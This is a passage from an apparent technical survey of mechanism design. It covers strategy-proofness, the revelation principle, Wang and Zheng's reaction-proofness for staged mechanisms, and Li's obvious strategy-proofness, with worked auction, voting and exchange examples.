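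The theorem covers trees because a tree is a game form whose strategies are complete plans. Any choice of one plan per agent leads to an end point and so to an outcome. Information sets limit which plans an agent can make, but the theorem does not depend on the form or number of strategies. It therefore applies to run-off elections, committees that vote on amendments one by one, and ballots on which voters grade candidates instead of ranking them.

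Chance moves allow slightly more, because the players' plans then lead to a lottery over outcomes. Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, calls a game form unilateral if only one player can influence the outcome, and duple if it allows only two final outcomes. If every player has a dominant strategy whatever her utilities are, the game form must be a random mixture of these two kinds. For example, an organiser can draw a voter by lot and elect her favourite, or draw two candidates by lot and hold a majority vote between them. These procedures have no fixed dictator, but they may elect a candidate whom nearly everyone dislikes.

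### Escaping through restricted preferences

The proof above relies on voters being able to have any ranking, so it may fail if some rankings cannot occur. The rule from the first section that elects L, M or R has three possible outcomes, two voters and no dictator, yet it is strategy-proof. Gibbard's theorem does not apply to it because no voter ranks M last. A voter who ranked L first, R second and M last would have no dominant strategy. If the other voter reported R, she would do better by reporting R, which would elect R, than by reporting L, which would elect M. If the other voter reported L, she would get L only by reporting L.

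Preferences of this kind are single-peaked. The candidates stand on a line, and each voter likes them less the further they are from her favourite on either side. With an odd number of voters, electing the median favourite is strategy-proof. If the favourites are at positions 2, 5 and 9, position 5 wins. The voter at 2 can change this only by reporting a position above 5, which moves the winner further away from her. The voter at 9 can change it only by reporting a position below 5, which also moves the winner further away from her. The voter at 5 already has her favourite. Wang and Zheng's voting rule works the same way, with a fixed third vote for M.

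Money offers another escape if each person's utility is the value she places on the decision minus what she pays. The second-price auction and Edward Clarke's scheme for public projects both rely on this. Suppose three households must choose between a playground and a garden. Two prefer the playground, by 30 and 20, and the third prefers the garden by 40. Clarke's scheme picks the playground, since 50 exceeds 40, and charges each household the loss that its report causes the others. Without the first household, the garden would have won by 40 to 20, so the first household pays 20. The second pays 10 and the third pays nothing. If the third household claimed 60, it would get the garden but pay 50 for something worth 40 to it. As in the second-price auction, a spiteful participant may still gain by misreporting. If the third household enjoyed seeing its neighbours pay, it would claim 45 instead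 of 40 and raise the first household's bill from 20 to 25.

Not every natural restriction helps. Dasgupta and colleagues consider consumers who divide fixed stocks of goods, care only about their own share, always want more, and prefer balanced bundles to extreme ones. With two consumers, any efficient and strategy-proof rule gives everything to the same person every time. With three, an efficient and strategy-proof rule need not have a dictator, because the third consumer's report could decide which of the other two gets everything. This is an unattractive way to share goods, but nobody can gain by lying, since the third consumer gets nothing either way. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore go too far in stating that one consumer must be a dictator however many there are.

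### Why the converse fails

If a rule is strategy-proof, honesty is a dominant strategy in its direct mechanism, but not necessarily in every game tree for the rule, as Ann's auction shows.

Strategy-proofness only requires f(θ_i, θ_−i) to be at least as good for agent i as f(θ′_i, θ_−i), with θ_−i held fixed. In a tree, the others can react to what i does. Honesty is therefore dominant only if f(θ_i, θ_−i) is also at least as good for i as f(θ′_i, θ′_−i) whenever a single plan has the others act as θ_−i if i acts as θ_i, and as θ′_−i if i acts as θ′_i.

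For ex post equilibrium, the converse does hold in gradual mechanisms. If the other agents are honest, they act according to their true types θ_−i whatever agent i does. Any plan she follows therefore leads to f(θ′_i, θ_−i) for some type θ′_i, and strategy-proofness implies that she does at least as well by being honest. So when a strategy-proof rule is split into stages, honesty may no longer be a dominant strategy, but it is still a best reply when the others are honest.

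For some strategy-proof rules, honesty is no longer dominant in any staged version where an agent learns something about the others. Suppose two neighbours each say whether they want a tree in their own garden, and each gets what she asks for. Each values having her own garden the way she likes it at 1 and a view of a tree next door at 5. If they answer at the same time, honesty is dominant because neither can affect what the other asks for. If the second neighbour hears the first answer, however, she may plan to ask for a tree only if the first neighbour does. A first neighbour who does not want a tree then gets 5 by asking for one and only 1 by being honest.

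Wang and Zheng characterise such rules by considering the smallest possible leak of information, in which one agent learns only which of two groups the others' types belong to and can use this only to choose between two reports. If at least one such leak gives no other agent a reason to lie, the organiser can build a staged version around it that keeps honesty dominant. Otherwise, no staged version can. For some rules, agents can safely learn much more, as in the clock auction.

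### Other standards of good behaviour

In dominant strategies, a game tree can achieve nothing that a direct mechanism cannot. To see why, suppose an agent learns one of several facts about the others before she reports. If, after each fact, honesty is at least as good as a certain lie in every case that remains possible, then it is at least as good in every case, so she did not need to learn the fact. Likewise, if honesty has the higher expected utility after each fact, it also has the higher expected utility before she learns anything, which is why the principle also holds for Bayesian equilibrium in trees where agents have perfect recall.

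Obvious dominance, which requires the worst result of honesty to be at least as good as the best result of a lie, does not always carry over from a game tree to the direct mechanism. Suppose honesty gives an agent 6 and a lie gives her 4 if her rival is weak, while honesty gives her 2 and the lie gives her 1 if the rival is strong. If she knows the rival's strength, honesty is obviously dominant in both cases. If she does not, it is not obviously dominant, because honesty's worst result, 2, is below the lie's best result, 4. A tree that reveals the rival's strength before she chooses can therefore make honesty obviously dominant for her even when the direct mechanism does not. The closest substitute for the revelation principle is a theorem in *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness* that allows the organiser to consider only trees where agents reveal their types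 gradually.

Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, proves that even for Bayesian equilibrium, a designer can replace any simultaneous mechanism with a truthful direct one in every environment, without loss, only if she assumes that agents will play the equilibrium she likes best. In one of the paper's examples, two agents each report 0 or 1, and each wants to be honest if the other is honest and to lie if the other lies, so both lying is also an equilibrium. The designer can remove this equilibrium by adding a message that is better for an agent than any false report, but worse than the truth once nobody submits false reports. A direct mechanism cannot include this message because it lets agents report only their types. If values are private, types are independent and utility is linear in money, payments let the designer get arbitrarily close to the same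 payoff with a direct mechanism whose only equilibrium is truthful.

*The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2021) shows that extra messages also matter in games where players receive information over time and take actions of their own, while a mediator collects reports and recommends actions. In these games, the revelation principle would let the mediator use only honest reports and recommendations that players obey. It holds for Nash equilibrium but can fail for sequential equilibrium, which requires reasonable beliefs and optimal play even after unexpected events.

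In their example, player 1 chooses A, B or C and then sees a signal, n or p, with equal probability. The mediator chooses A or B. Player 1 gains 1 if her choice differs from the mediator's, loses 1 if player 2 punishes her, and loses 3 if she picks C. She will avoid a mismatch only if player 2 is willing to punish one. But punishing lowers player 2's payoff unless player 1 chose C and saw p. If player 1 picked C by mistake, she would report whichever signal made punishment less likely. Player 2 could then never assign a probability above one half to her having seen p, and would refuse to punish.

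The solution is to add a message that the mediator never sends in equilibrium. This "free pass" tells player 1 that her reports will almost certainly have no consequences, so she has no reason to lie about C and p. When player 2 sees a mismatch and a recommendation to punish, he can believe that the mediator sent the pass by mistake and that player 1 then chose C and honestly reported p. This belief makes punishing optimal for him, so the threat is credible. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that one extra message per player per period is always enough.

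This failure occurs only when players have both private information and actions of their own. When they only report their types and the mediator chooses the outcome, as in the mechanisms considered here, Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that the revelation principle holds for sequential equilibrium too.

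## How learning about others' moves can make lying pay

Honesty is dominant in a game tree only if the rule is strategy-proof and the tree does not reveal earlier moves in a way that lets an agent gain by lying. Suppose three agents share out three items, a, b and c, by serial dictatorship. Agent 1 gets her favourite item, agent 2 gets his favourite of the remaining two, and agent 3 gets the last one. Wang and Zheng compare two trees for this rule. In the first, agent 1 names her favourite item, and agent 2 hears her choice before naming his favourite of the rest. Honesty is dominant for everyone. In the second, agent 2 reports his whole ranking before agent 1 chooses, and she hears whether he put a on top. She can plan to take a if he did and b if he did not. Under that plan, if agent 2 ranks a first, b second and c third, he gets b by reporting honestly and a by falsely putting b on top.

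In both trees, one agent learns about another's report. Agent 2 cannot use what he learns to hurt agent 1, because she already has her item by then, but agent 1 can use what she learns to hurt agent 2, because his item still depends on what she takes. Wang and Zheng use this observation to derive exact conditions for gradual mechanisms, the trees in which each of an agent's reports narrows down that agent's earlier ones.

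### Three ways to rewrite a tree

Their method is to reduce a tree to the direct mechanism in small steps and to find the kind of step that can affect incentives. They need three kinds:

- Splitting adds one more report at the end of the game, where it can no longer change the outcome.
- Coalescing merges two successive moves by the same agent if she learns nothing between them.
- Illuminating divides one of an agent's information sets into two, so that she can tell apart histories that used to look the same to her.

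The voting rule from the first section elects L if both voters report L, R if both report R, and M otherwise. Suppose the organiser uses the following tree. Voter 1 says whether she is of type M, and voter 2 hears the answer. If it was yes, voter 2 says whether she is of type M too, although M has already won. If it was no, voter 2 reports L, M or R, and voter 1 then reports L or R without hearing what voter 2 said. Five steps turn this tree into the direct mechanism:

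1. Splitting: if voter 1 said yes and voter 2 said no, ask voter 2 to add whether she is of type L or R. M wins either way.
2. Coalescing: voter 2 learns nothing between these two answers, so let her report L, M or R at once.
3. Coalescing: voter 1 learns nothing between her own two answers, so let her report L, M or R at the start. Voter 2 still hears only whether that report was M.
4. Illuminating in reverse: stop telling voter 2 whether voter 1 reported M.
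5. Coalescing: voter 2 now hears nothing before she reports, so let both voters report at the same time.

Wang and Zheng prove that a sequence of this kind exists for every gradual mechanism.

Neither splitting nor coalescing affects incentives. Splitting turns each of the agent's old plans into two new plans with the same outcome, and nobody moves afterwards. Coalescing lets an agent who learns nothing between two moves make both choices at the earlier move, and the other agents learn exactly what they learned before.

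Illuminating keeps the histories, the outcomes and everybody else's information as they were, but gives one agent more plans to choose from. This doesn't weaken her own reasons to be honest, since she gains nothing by mixing the behaviour of different types when the others' plans are fixed. It can weaken the other agents' reasons, because honesty now has to be their best choice against plans that did not exist before, such as agent 1's plan to take whichever item agent 2 seems to want. Hiding information removes plans, so it can never stop honesty from being dominant.

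So if a rule is strategy-proof but honesty is not dominant in one of its trees, the cause must be something an agent learns as the game is played.

### When a disclosure is harmless

Suppose there are only two agents, i and j, and the organiser divides j's possible types into two groups and tells i which group j's report belongs to. Honesty remains dominant for j if

u_j(f(θ_i, θ_j), θ_j) ≥ u_j(f(θ′_i, θ′_j), θ_j)

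whenever θ_j and θ′_j belong to different groups, for all reports θ_i and θ′_i that i can still make. Since i may respond to the truth with one report and to the lie with another, the worst result of the truth has to be at least as good for j as the best result of the lie.

The voting rule meets this condition even if voter 2 hears voter 1's exact report. For example, if voter 1 is of type L, M is both the worst result they can get by telling the truth and the best result they can get by lying.

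The second-price auction in which Ben hears Ann's bid fails the same test. If Ann values the item at 6, a truthful bid and a bid of 5 can each earn her anything from 0 to 6, depending on Ben's reply. The second mover has more left to decide in the auction than under the voting rule. Voter 1's report leaves voter 2 a choice between at most two neighbouring candidates, whereas Ben can still set almost any price or take the item himself.

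With more than two agents, the definition has to allow for what the others do. Suppose an illumination divides agent i's information set I into I¹ and I². Wang and Zheng call it incentive-preserving if, for every other agent j,

u_j(f(θ¹), θ¹_j) ≥ u_j(f(θ²), θ¹_j)

for all type profiles θ¹ and θ² that meet three requirements:

- Agent i's types in both profiles fit what she reported before reaching I.
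- The other agents' types lead to I¹ in the profile θ¹ and to I² in the profile θ².
- A single list of plans for everyone except i and j fits both profiles.

The labels I¹ and I² are interchangeable, so the inequality must hold for j's honest types on either side of the division.

The requirement about the single list of plans makes the condition less strict than a plain comparison of worst and best results. Wang and Zheng illustrate this with four voters and five candidates, A to E. Voters of type A rank the candidates in alphabetical order, and voters of type E rank them in reverse. The rule elects A if all four report A, B if three do, C if two do, D if one does and E if nobody does. The voters report one after another. Voter 3 hears voter 1's report, and the others hear nothing. Each cell of the table lists two possible winners, and voter 3's report decides between them.

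| Voters 2 and 4 report | Voter 1 reports A | Voter 1 reports E |
|---|---|---|
| Both A | A or B | B or C |
| One A, one E | B or C | C or D |
| Both E | C or D | D or E |

In every row, a voter 1 of type A likes both results of telling the truth at least as much as either result of lying. The same holds for type E, whose truthful report is type A's lie. The disclosure is therefore harmless. It would look dangerous if we compared results from different rows, because the truth can lead to D and the lie to B.

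Now suppose voter 4 also hears voter 1's report. Voters 3 and 4 can both plan to report the opposite of voter 1's report. If voter 1 is of type A and voter 2 reports A, reporting truthfully produces two votes for A and elects C. Reporting E produces three votes for A and elects B, which voter 1 prefers. Informing only one of voters 3 and 4 is harmless, but informing both gives voter 1 a reason to lie. An organiser therefore has to test each disclosure in the game tree that already includes the earlier ones.

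Wang and Zheng's characterisation applies to any gradual mechanism for a strategy-proof rule and any sequence of the three kinds of steps that reduces it to the direct mechanism. Truth-telling is dominant in the tree exactly when every illumination in the sequence is incentive-preserving. Reading the sequence backwards shows why. Truth-telling is dominant in the direct mechanism, splitting and coalescing do not affect this, and each illumination preserves it only if it passes the test. Later illuminations cannot undo a harmful one, because they only add more plans.

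### Reaction-proofness

Finding such a sequence for a large tree is laborious. Wang and Zheng's other characterisation applies to the tree as it stands. It uses reaction-proofness, which requires that no agent's reaction to new information harms another agent's incentive to be truthful.

To state this precisely, take two agents i and j. Let I¹ and I² be two different information sets that agent i may reach next after making the same choice at the same earlier information set. She arrives at one or the other only because of what somebody else did. Let h¹ be a history in I¹ and h² a history in I², and suppose that both can occur under one list s_−ij of plans for everyone except i and j. Reaction-proofness requires that

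u_j(f(θ¹), θ¹_j) ≥ u_j(f(θ²), θ¹_j)

for every type profile θ¹ compatible with h¹ and s_−ij and every type profile θ² compatible with h² and s_−ij.

A gradual mechanism for a strategy-proof rule makes truth-telling dominant if and only if it is reaction-proof. The test involves only one agent's reaction at one point. This is enough because every profitable lie must pass through such a point, even if the manipulation takes a long chain of moves by many agents.

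Suppose agent j gains by lying against some fixed plans of the others. The truth and the lie then lead to different end points. If a single list of types for the other agents were compatible with both end points, j would also gain by telling this lie in the direct mechanism, which strategy-proofness rules out. So at least one other agent, i, must have made reports on the two paths that no single type could have made. Her plan is fixed, so she takes the same action whenever she is at the same information set. Since both paths start at the root, she must have gone through the same information sets and made the same choices until she arrived at two different information sets. The definition applies to this pair, and reaction-proofness implies that j cannot have gained.

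Conversely, if the inequality fails for some pair, agent j prefers the lie when agent i's plan is to report as type θ¹_i after I¹ and as type θ²_i everywhere else.

The test can be shortened further by checking only the agents who are among the first to learn what j did. If no agent can reach two different information sets after making the same choice, nothing needs to be checked. *Menu mechanisms* (Mackenzie and Zhou, 2022) gives an example from school choice. In student-proposing deferred acceptance, students apply to their favourite schools, each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority and rejects the rest, and rejected students apply elsewhere. Suppose a student hears only about her own rejections. After she applies to a school, either it rejects her and she names another one, or she never has to decide anything again. She learns something from a rejection,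 but she can use it in only one situation, so she cannot treat one rival's behaviour differently from another's. Since the rule is strategy-proof for students, honesty is also dominant in this staged version.

### A simpler test

Checking reaction-proofness may still require j to consider every combination of other people's plans, as voter 1 had to consider three rows of the table. Wang and Zheng therefore offer a stricter condition that is easier to verify. A tree is strongly reaction-proof if, whenever agent i can react to agent j at two histories h¹ and h² that fit a common list of plans for the others, at least one of these histories leaves j indifferent among all remaining outcomes, whatever her type is.

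The two-agent case shows why this suffices. Suppose that after j tells the truth, i's report makes no difference to how good the outcome is for j. We can then compare the truth with the lie as if i made the same report after both, namely the one i plans to make after the lie. Strategy-proofness implies that, with i's report fixed, the truth is at least as good for j as the lie. If i's report instead makes no difference to j after the lie, the same argument works with i's report fixed at the one i makes after the truth. Wang and Zheng extend the proof to any number of agents.

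The voting tree in which voter 2 hears only whether voter 1 reported M is strongly reaction-proof, because M has already won if voter 1 reported M. If voter 2 hears the exact report, the tree is no longer strongly reaction-proof, because the winner can still be L or M after a report of L, and M or R after a report of R. Honesty is still dominant in this second tree, so honesty can be dominant even when a tree fails the simpler test of strong reaction-proofness.

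### Rules that work only in one shot

For some strategy-proof rules, such as the previous section's rule for two neighbours and their trees, every disclosure gives someone a reason to lie. Wang and Zheng's test for such rules checks only the smallest disclosures, in which one agent postpones choosing between two of her types until she has heard which of two groups the others' exact types belong to.

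No staged version is safe exactly when every such leak gives someone a reason to lie. In symbols, for every choice of i, her two types and the two groups, there must be an agent j and two type profiles that differ only in the types of i and j, with the others' types in different groups, such that

u_j(f(θ²), θ¹_j) > u_j(f(θ¹), θ¹_j).

A second-price auction with two bidders is a rule of this kind if each bidder values the item at 1 or 2 and a fair lottery breaks ties. The only thing bidder 2 could learn is bidder 1's bid, and she could plan to match it. Suppose bidder 1 values the item at 2. If she bids 2, both bid 2 and the winner pays 2, so bidder 1 earns 0. If she bids 1, both bid 1 and she has an even chance of winning at a price of 1, so she earns 0.5 on average. The same holds with the bidders' roles exchanged, so only sealed bids make honesty dominant. With a third possible value,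 honesty can also be dominant in a clock auction where both bidders move simultaneously at a price of 1 and learn the result before the price rises to 2.

### What an auctioneer can announce

Letting bidders see more of a clock auction makes it easier to trust the auctioneer, and secrecy can be costly or impractical. But bidders who see each other's moves may stay in just to make a rival pay more. Wang and Zheng look for the exact limit on what the auctioneer can let bidders see in the larger clock auction from the first section, where values are whole numbers from 1 to m and a lottery breaks ties.

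Everything that happened at earlier prices can be public. Suppose bidder i can react at a price of 7 to whether bidder j left at 4. If j left, the auction went on without her and she has lost, so nothing i does can affect her. The tree is therefore strongly reaction-proof with respect to past prices.

A bidder may gain by lying if others can react to her move at the current price. Suppose m = 10, two bidders remain at a price of 5, and bidder 2 learns whether bidder 1 stays or leaves before deciding herself. Bidder 2 plans to leave if bidder 1 leaves and to stay until the end otherwise. Bidder 1 values the item at 10. If bidder 1 is honest and stays, the price rises to 10 and winning is worth nothing to her. If she leaves at 5, bidder 2 leaves too, and the lottery gives bidder 1 an even chance of winning the item at that price. This is worth 2.5 to her, so she does better by lying.

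The danger disappears once another bidder has certainly stayed. Wang and Zheng show this with three bidders and values of 1 or 2. At a price of 1, bidders 1 and 2 decide simultaneously, and bidder 3 then hears whether both stayed. Bidder 1's move can affect what bidder 3 hears only if bidder 2 stays, and in that case bidder 1 loses the auction by leaving, whatever bidder 3 does. If bidder 1 also stays, the price rises to 2. A bidder with a value of 2 then gains nothing by winning, and a bidder with a value of 1 loses 1. Bidder 3's reaction can change bidder 1's chance of winning, but it cannot make lying more profitable than bidding honestly.

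This leads to what Wang and Zheng call the open-by-two ascending-price auction. At each price, the remaining bidders move in a fixed order and see every move from earlier prices. If at least two bidders have already stayed at the current price, the next bidder also sees all moves made so far at that price. Otherwise, the next bidder learns only that at most one has stayed.

Suppose four bidders remain at a price of 5. Bidder 1 leaves and bidder 2 stays. Bidder 3 hears that at most one of them has stayed, and stays too. Bidder 4 sees all three moves but cannot use them to punish bidder 2 for staying. If bidder 2 had left, bidder 3 would have heard the same message and still stayed, so bidder 2 would have lost whatever bidder 4 did. Bidder 2's outcome is therefore already settled in one of the two histories that bidder 4 can distinguish. The same argument works for the other bidders.

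Truth-telling is thus dominant in the open-by-two auction, and Wang and Zheng prove that it would no longer be dominant if the auctioneer disclosed anything more. Any more detailed message would let some bidder learn whether one particular rival has stayed when, for all she knows, everyone else is leaving. That rival might then do better by leaving early and sharing in the lottery.

This limit depends on breaking ties by lottery. If every tie went to the tied bidder who moves latest in the fixed order, a bidder who left before another had moved would lose at once. The auctioneer could then announce each move immediately, but the rule would favour some bidders over others.

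### Exchange without money

Wang and Zheng also apply their test to markets in which people trade indivisible objects, such as houses, without money. In the top trading cycles procedure, each agent starts with one object and points to the owner of their favourite object, possibly themselves. At least one cycle always forms, and the agents in it trade along it and leave. The rest then point again, choosing among the remaining objects.

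Szilvia Pápai's hierarchical exchange rules generalise this procedure. An agent can start with several objects or with none, and when an owner leaves, her unassigned objects pass to other agents according to a fixed order of inheritance. Serial dictatorship is a special case in which one agent owns everything at the start and the next in line inherits whatever she doesn't take. All hierarchical exchange rules are strategy-proof.

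The staged version that Wang and Zheng examine extends a design by Chew and Wang, known as the renunciation-designation-assertion mechanism. It works in rounds:

1. Owners say in turn whether they want to keep to their own objects. If one of them does, she takes her favourite among those and leaves.
2. If all of them give up their own objects, each owner names another owner who has the object she wants most. Nobody else sees whom she names.
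3. When these choices form a cycle, each agent in it picks an object from the owner she named, and they all leave.

A named partner stays in place until leaving the market. If someone else takes an object that might have been an agent's favourite, she starts again with all the remaining objects. These rules ensure that her reports never contradict each other and that the mechanism is gradual.

Without secrecy in the middle step, an agent could gain by lying. Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 own a, b and c. Agent 1 ranks b first, c second and a third, and all three agents give up their own objects. They name partners in the order 1, 2, 3, and agent 2 plans to name agent 3. If agent 3 could see agent 1's choice, he might plan to name agent 1 if she named him, and agent 2 if she named agent 2. If agent 1 honestly names agent 2, the other two trade with each other and she is left with a. She does better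 by naming agent 3, because she then trades with him and gets c.

When agent 3 cannot see agent 1's choice, he has to name the same partner whether she is honest or lies. If he names agent 2, agent 1 gets *a* either way. If he names agent 1, she completes a cycle of three and gets *b* by being honest, but gets *c* by lying, so honesty is at least as good for her in both cases.

Wang and Zheng prove that honesty is a dominant strategy in this mechanism for every hierarchical exchange rule. An agent can affect what others see or must decide in later rounds only by leaving the market, and by then her own object is fixed. The mechanism is therefore strongly reaction-proof.

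### Menu mechanisms and the limits of the framework

Some staged procedures, such as an auction in which a bidder can drop out and later come back, are not gradual mechanisms. Dropping out at 4 declares a value of 4, and coming back contradicts that declaration. An organiser can prune any dominant-strategy mechanism into a gradual one, but pruning a manipulable mechanism may remove the reactions that made lying worthwhile. Anyone assessing an existing procedure with contradictory actions therefore has to check those actions separately.

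For menu mechanisms, where agents pick their favourites from a series of menus, Mackenzie and Zhou arrive at a similar condition, also called reaction-proofness. If one agent can tell apart two ways another has behaved, the other agent's assignment must already be fixed in at least one of the two cases. Wang and Zheng's strong reaction-proofness adapts this condition by replacing the fixed assignment with indifference, so it also applies to elections and other settings where everyone cares about the same outcome.

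Mackenzie and Zhou show that agents can sometimes react to each other's moves even when all moves are hidden. In one of their serial dictatorships, nobody sees what anyone else picks, but the menu that agent 1 receives depends on agent 2's earlier pick. Agent 1 can work out this pick from the menu and take the object that agent 2 seems to want. The order of moves can also reveal information. In a top trading cycles procedure where agents point to objects, their choices may determine whether another agent has her turn before or after some trade. If she can tell from her menu whether the trade has happened, she can react to an agent who has not yet received anything. Mackenzie and Zhou avoid this by always calling on the lowest-numbered agent among those who need to choose.

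Their main result gives sufficient conditions for picking one's favourite from every menu to be dominant everywhere, including after one's own mistakes:

- The rule is strategy-proof, and the menu mechanism produces its outcomes when everyone picks favourites.
- The tree is reaction-proof in their sense.
- Agents could have any strict ranking of their possible assignments.
- For each agent, either no later menu contains anything she has already picked, or no later menu contains anything she has already passed over.

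The proof replaces the other agents' plans one at a time with the honest plan of some type. If an agent cannot distinguish the deviator's honesty from the deviation, some type would honestly make the same choices she does. If she can distinguish them, the deviator's assignment is already fixed under one of them, and we can choose a type that matches her behaviour under the other. The deviator still gains after every replacement, so the deviation would be profitable even when everyone else is honest. Mackenzie and Zhou rule this out separately.

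These conditions guarantee more than Wang and Zheng's test but cover fewer cases. Wang and Zheng's plain reaction-proofness is necessary and sufficient, and they do not require every strict ranking to be possible. This matters for auctions, where nobody prefers paying more for the same item. Mackenzie and Zhou can handle auctions only indirectly, by adding unrealistic preferences to the model and then deleting the parts of the tree that only those preferences would reach. *Pick-an-object Mechanisms* (2020) studies a narrower family in which each agent must receive the last object she picked, which limits the rules an organiser can implement. In a menu mechanism an agent may receive something she never picked, and every rule has a menu mechanism version.

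Even when honesty is dominant, other plans may be dominant too and may produce the wrong outcome. Mackenzie and Zhou give an example in which agent 1 always receives a, and agent 2 receives a or b, whichever agent 1 ranks higher. Agent 1 gets a whatever she reports, so she has no reason to prefer honesty to lying. To exclude such rules, Mackenzie and Zhou also require that agents are never indifferent between two assignments of their own and that the rule is group strategy-proof, meaning that no group can misreport together so that one member gains and none loses. The rule in the example is not group strategy-proof because agent 1 could lie to help agent 2 at no loss to herself. With these additional requirements, every combination of plans that are dominant everywhere leads to the outcome that the rule prescribes.

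Running a mechanism in stages also takes time. Mackenzie and Zhou warn that calling on people one after another can create bottlenecks, as happened when clinical psychologists in the United States filled positions by telephone.

Hiding information helps to keep honesty dominant, but revealing it can make honesty obviously dominant, as in the previous section's example of the weak or strong rival. Mackenzie and Zhou find that these two aims can conflict. They construct a mechanism in which the organiser decides only whether one agent can tell two histories apart. If the agent cannot, honesty is dominant everywhere but not obviously dominant, whereas if she can, it is obviously dominant but no longer dominant everywhere.

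## Dominance that can be seen without reasoning case by case

An agent may not notice that honesty is dominant. In a sealed second-price auction, a bidder who values the item at 10 has to compare a bid of 10 with a bid of 12 separately for each bid her strongest rival might make. In a clock auction, she only has to decide whether to stay a little longer, and bidders in experiments make fewer mistakes. Honesty is dominant in both formats, so ordinary dominance does not explain the difference. Li therefore proposed a stricter standard, which compares the worst that can happen to an agent if she is honest with the best that can happen if she is not.

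### Worst case against best case

An earliest point of departure between two strategies is an information set that the agent can reach under either strategy and at which the two prescribe different actions. Before that point, she acts the same way under both. Two strategies can have several such points because the other agents' moves may lead her to different information sets.

Write g(h, s_i, s_−i) for the outcome when play starts from the history h and the agents follow these strategies from there. Truth-telling is obviously dominant for type θ_i if

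u_i(g(h, t_i(θ_i), s_−i), θ_i) ≥ u_i(g(h′, s_i, s′_−i), θ_i)

for every other strategy s_i, every earliest point of departure I between t_i(θ_i) and s_i, all histories h and h′ in I, and all strategies s_−i and s′_−i of the others. A tree is obviously strategy-proof, or OSP, if every type of every agent has an obviously dominant strategy. A rule is OSP if some such tree carries it out.

Ordinary dominance requires that telling the truth be at least as good as lying for any fixed strategies of the other players. Obvious dominance requires that the worst outcome the others could cause after the truth be at least as good as the best outcome they could cause after the lie. Every obviously dominant strategy is therefore dominant, but the converse need not hold.

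Li treats chance like another player. Suppose honesty leads to a fair lottery between 0 and 10, and a lie gives 4 for certain. Honesty is better on average but not obviously dominant, because its worst result, 0, is less than the 4 from lying.

If truth-telling is obviously dominant for every agent, then no group can deviate together in a way that makes each member strictly better off. One member has to depart from the truth first. From that point on, no deviation can give her more than honesty guarantees her, whatever her partners do, so she cannot strictly gain.

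### The bidder with a value of 10

Honesty is obviously dominant in a clock auction where a bidder who leaves always gets nothing. At a price of 6, a bidder who values the item at 10 can stay and plan to leave at 10. She then either wins at a price below 10 or gets nothing, so her worst result is 0, the same as if she leaves at 6. Once the price has reached 10, leaving gives her 0, and if she stays she can at best win at a price equal to her value, which is also worth 0.

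With sealed bids, the worst result of bidding 10 is also 0, since she may lose. But a bid of 12 might win the item at a price of 0, for a gain of 10. A bid of 10 would have won at that price too, but she can see this only by holding her rivals' bids fixed while she varies her own, which comparing worst and best results does not involve.

The two formats differ in their earliest point of departure. In the clock auction, the plans "leave at 10" and "leave at 12" call for different actions only once the price reaches 10. By then, nobody can still win at a price of 0, which was the case that made the higher bid look attractive in the sealed auction.

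Honesty can fail to be obviously dominant if a bidder who leaves can still win. In Wang and Zheng's clock auction, a lottery picks the winner if all remaining bidders leave at the same price. A bidder who values the item at 10 might then gain 4 by leaving at 6, but might get nothing by staying. So honesty is not obviously dominant in that auction, though it can be dominant.

### What an agent understands and what a designer can promise

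Li gives two characterisations of obvious dominance. One describes an agent who knows which results each of her plans might have, but cannot work out which results go together. Suppose she chooses between L and R while another player chooses between l and r. Her payoffs in two different mechanisms are as follows:

| | Mechanism 1: l | Mechanism 1: r | Mechanism 2: l | Mechanism 2: r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
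| She plays L | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| She plays R | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

In both mechanisms, L can give the agent 4 or 2, and R can give her 3 or 1. L is dominant in mechanism 1, but in mechanism 2, R is better when the other player chooses l. An agent who does not reason case by case cannot tell the two mechanisms apart, so she cannot recognise that L is dominant in mechanism 1.

More generally, an agent cannot distinguish two mechanisms if we can match up her information sets and actions so that the same sequences of her own experiences can occur in both, and each sequence can end in the same outcomes. Li proves that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when it is dominant in every mechanism that the agent cannot distinguish from the real one. If at some point the worst outcome from honesty is worse than the best outcome from lying, one can construct an indistinguishable mechanism in which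 honesty always leads to that worst outcome and the lie always leads to that best one.

The sealed second-price auction resembles the third-price auction, where the winner pays the third-highest bid, because in both a bidder either wins at a price no higher than her own bid or gets nothing. But if her rivals bid 11 and 4 in a third-price auction, a bidder with a value of 10 can bid 12, pay 4 and gain 6. Someone who confuses the two auctions therefore has a reason to overbid, whereas this kind of confusion does no harm in an ascending clock auction.

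The other characterisation concerns a designer whom the agents cannot fully trust. The designer talks to each agent privately and can make only commitments that the agent could check. Suppose a bidder with a value of 10 bids 10 in a sealed-bid second-price auction, and the highest rival bid is 6. The auctioneer could claim that the rival bid was 9 and charge 9, and the bidder would never know. A bidder who expects this should bid less than her value, as she would in a first-price auction. In a clock auction, a dishonest auctioneer could invent rivals to push up the price, but the bidder would still do best to stay until the price reaches 10. She can check for herself that she pays nothing if she leaves and the current price if she wins.

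Li calls such promises bilateral commitments and proves that they are enough to support a rule exactly when the rule is OSP. A promise that one agent can check amounts to a promise to run some mechanism she cannot distinguish from the announced one. By Li's other theorem, honesty is best in all such mechanisms exactly when it is obviously dominant in the announced one. The commitment theorem covers only the agents' incentives, and the auctioneer may still earn more by inventing rival bidders.

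### Why a one-shot version can lose the property

The revelation principle fails for obvious dominance, as the example of the weak or strong rival showed. It also fails for the second-price rule, whose direct mechanism is the sealed auction.

The proof for ordinary dominance does not work for obvious dominance because it uses the same reports by the other agents on both sides of the inequality. Obvious dominance compares outcomes under different reports, and which reports are possible depends on what the agent has already learned. At each price in a clock auction, a bidder learns that the auction has not ended. If the organiser turns the clock auction into a sealed one, the bidder loses this information, and the low prices it had ruled out become possible again.

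A designer can still narrow the search. If honesty is obviously dominant in a tree, it stays obviously dominant after she removes every branch that honest play never reaches. *A revelation principle for obviously strategy-proof implementation* (Mackenzie, 2020) shows that every OSP rule can be implemented by a mechanism in which agents take turns making public announcements about their private information, possibly after a random choice of the tree. These round table mechanisms serve a similar purpose to direct mechanisms, but the designer still has to find the right order of questions.

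### What happens when agents can see every move

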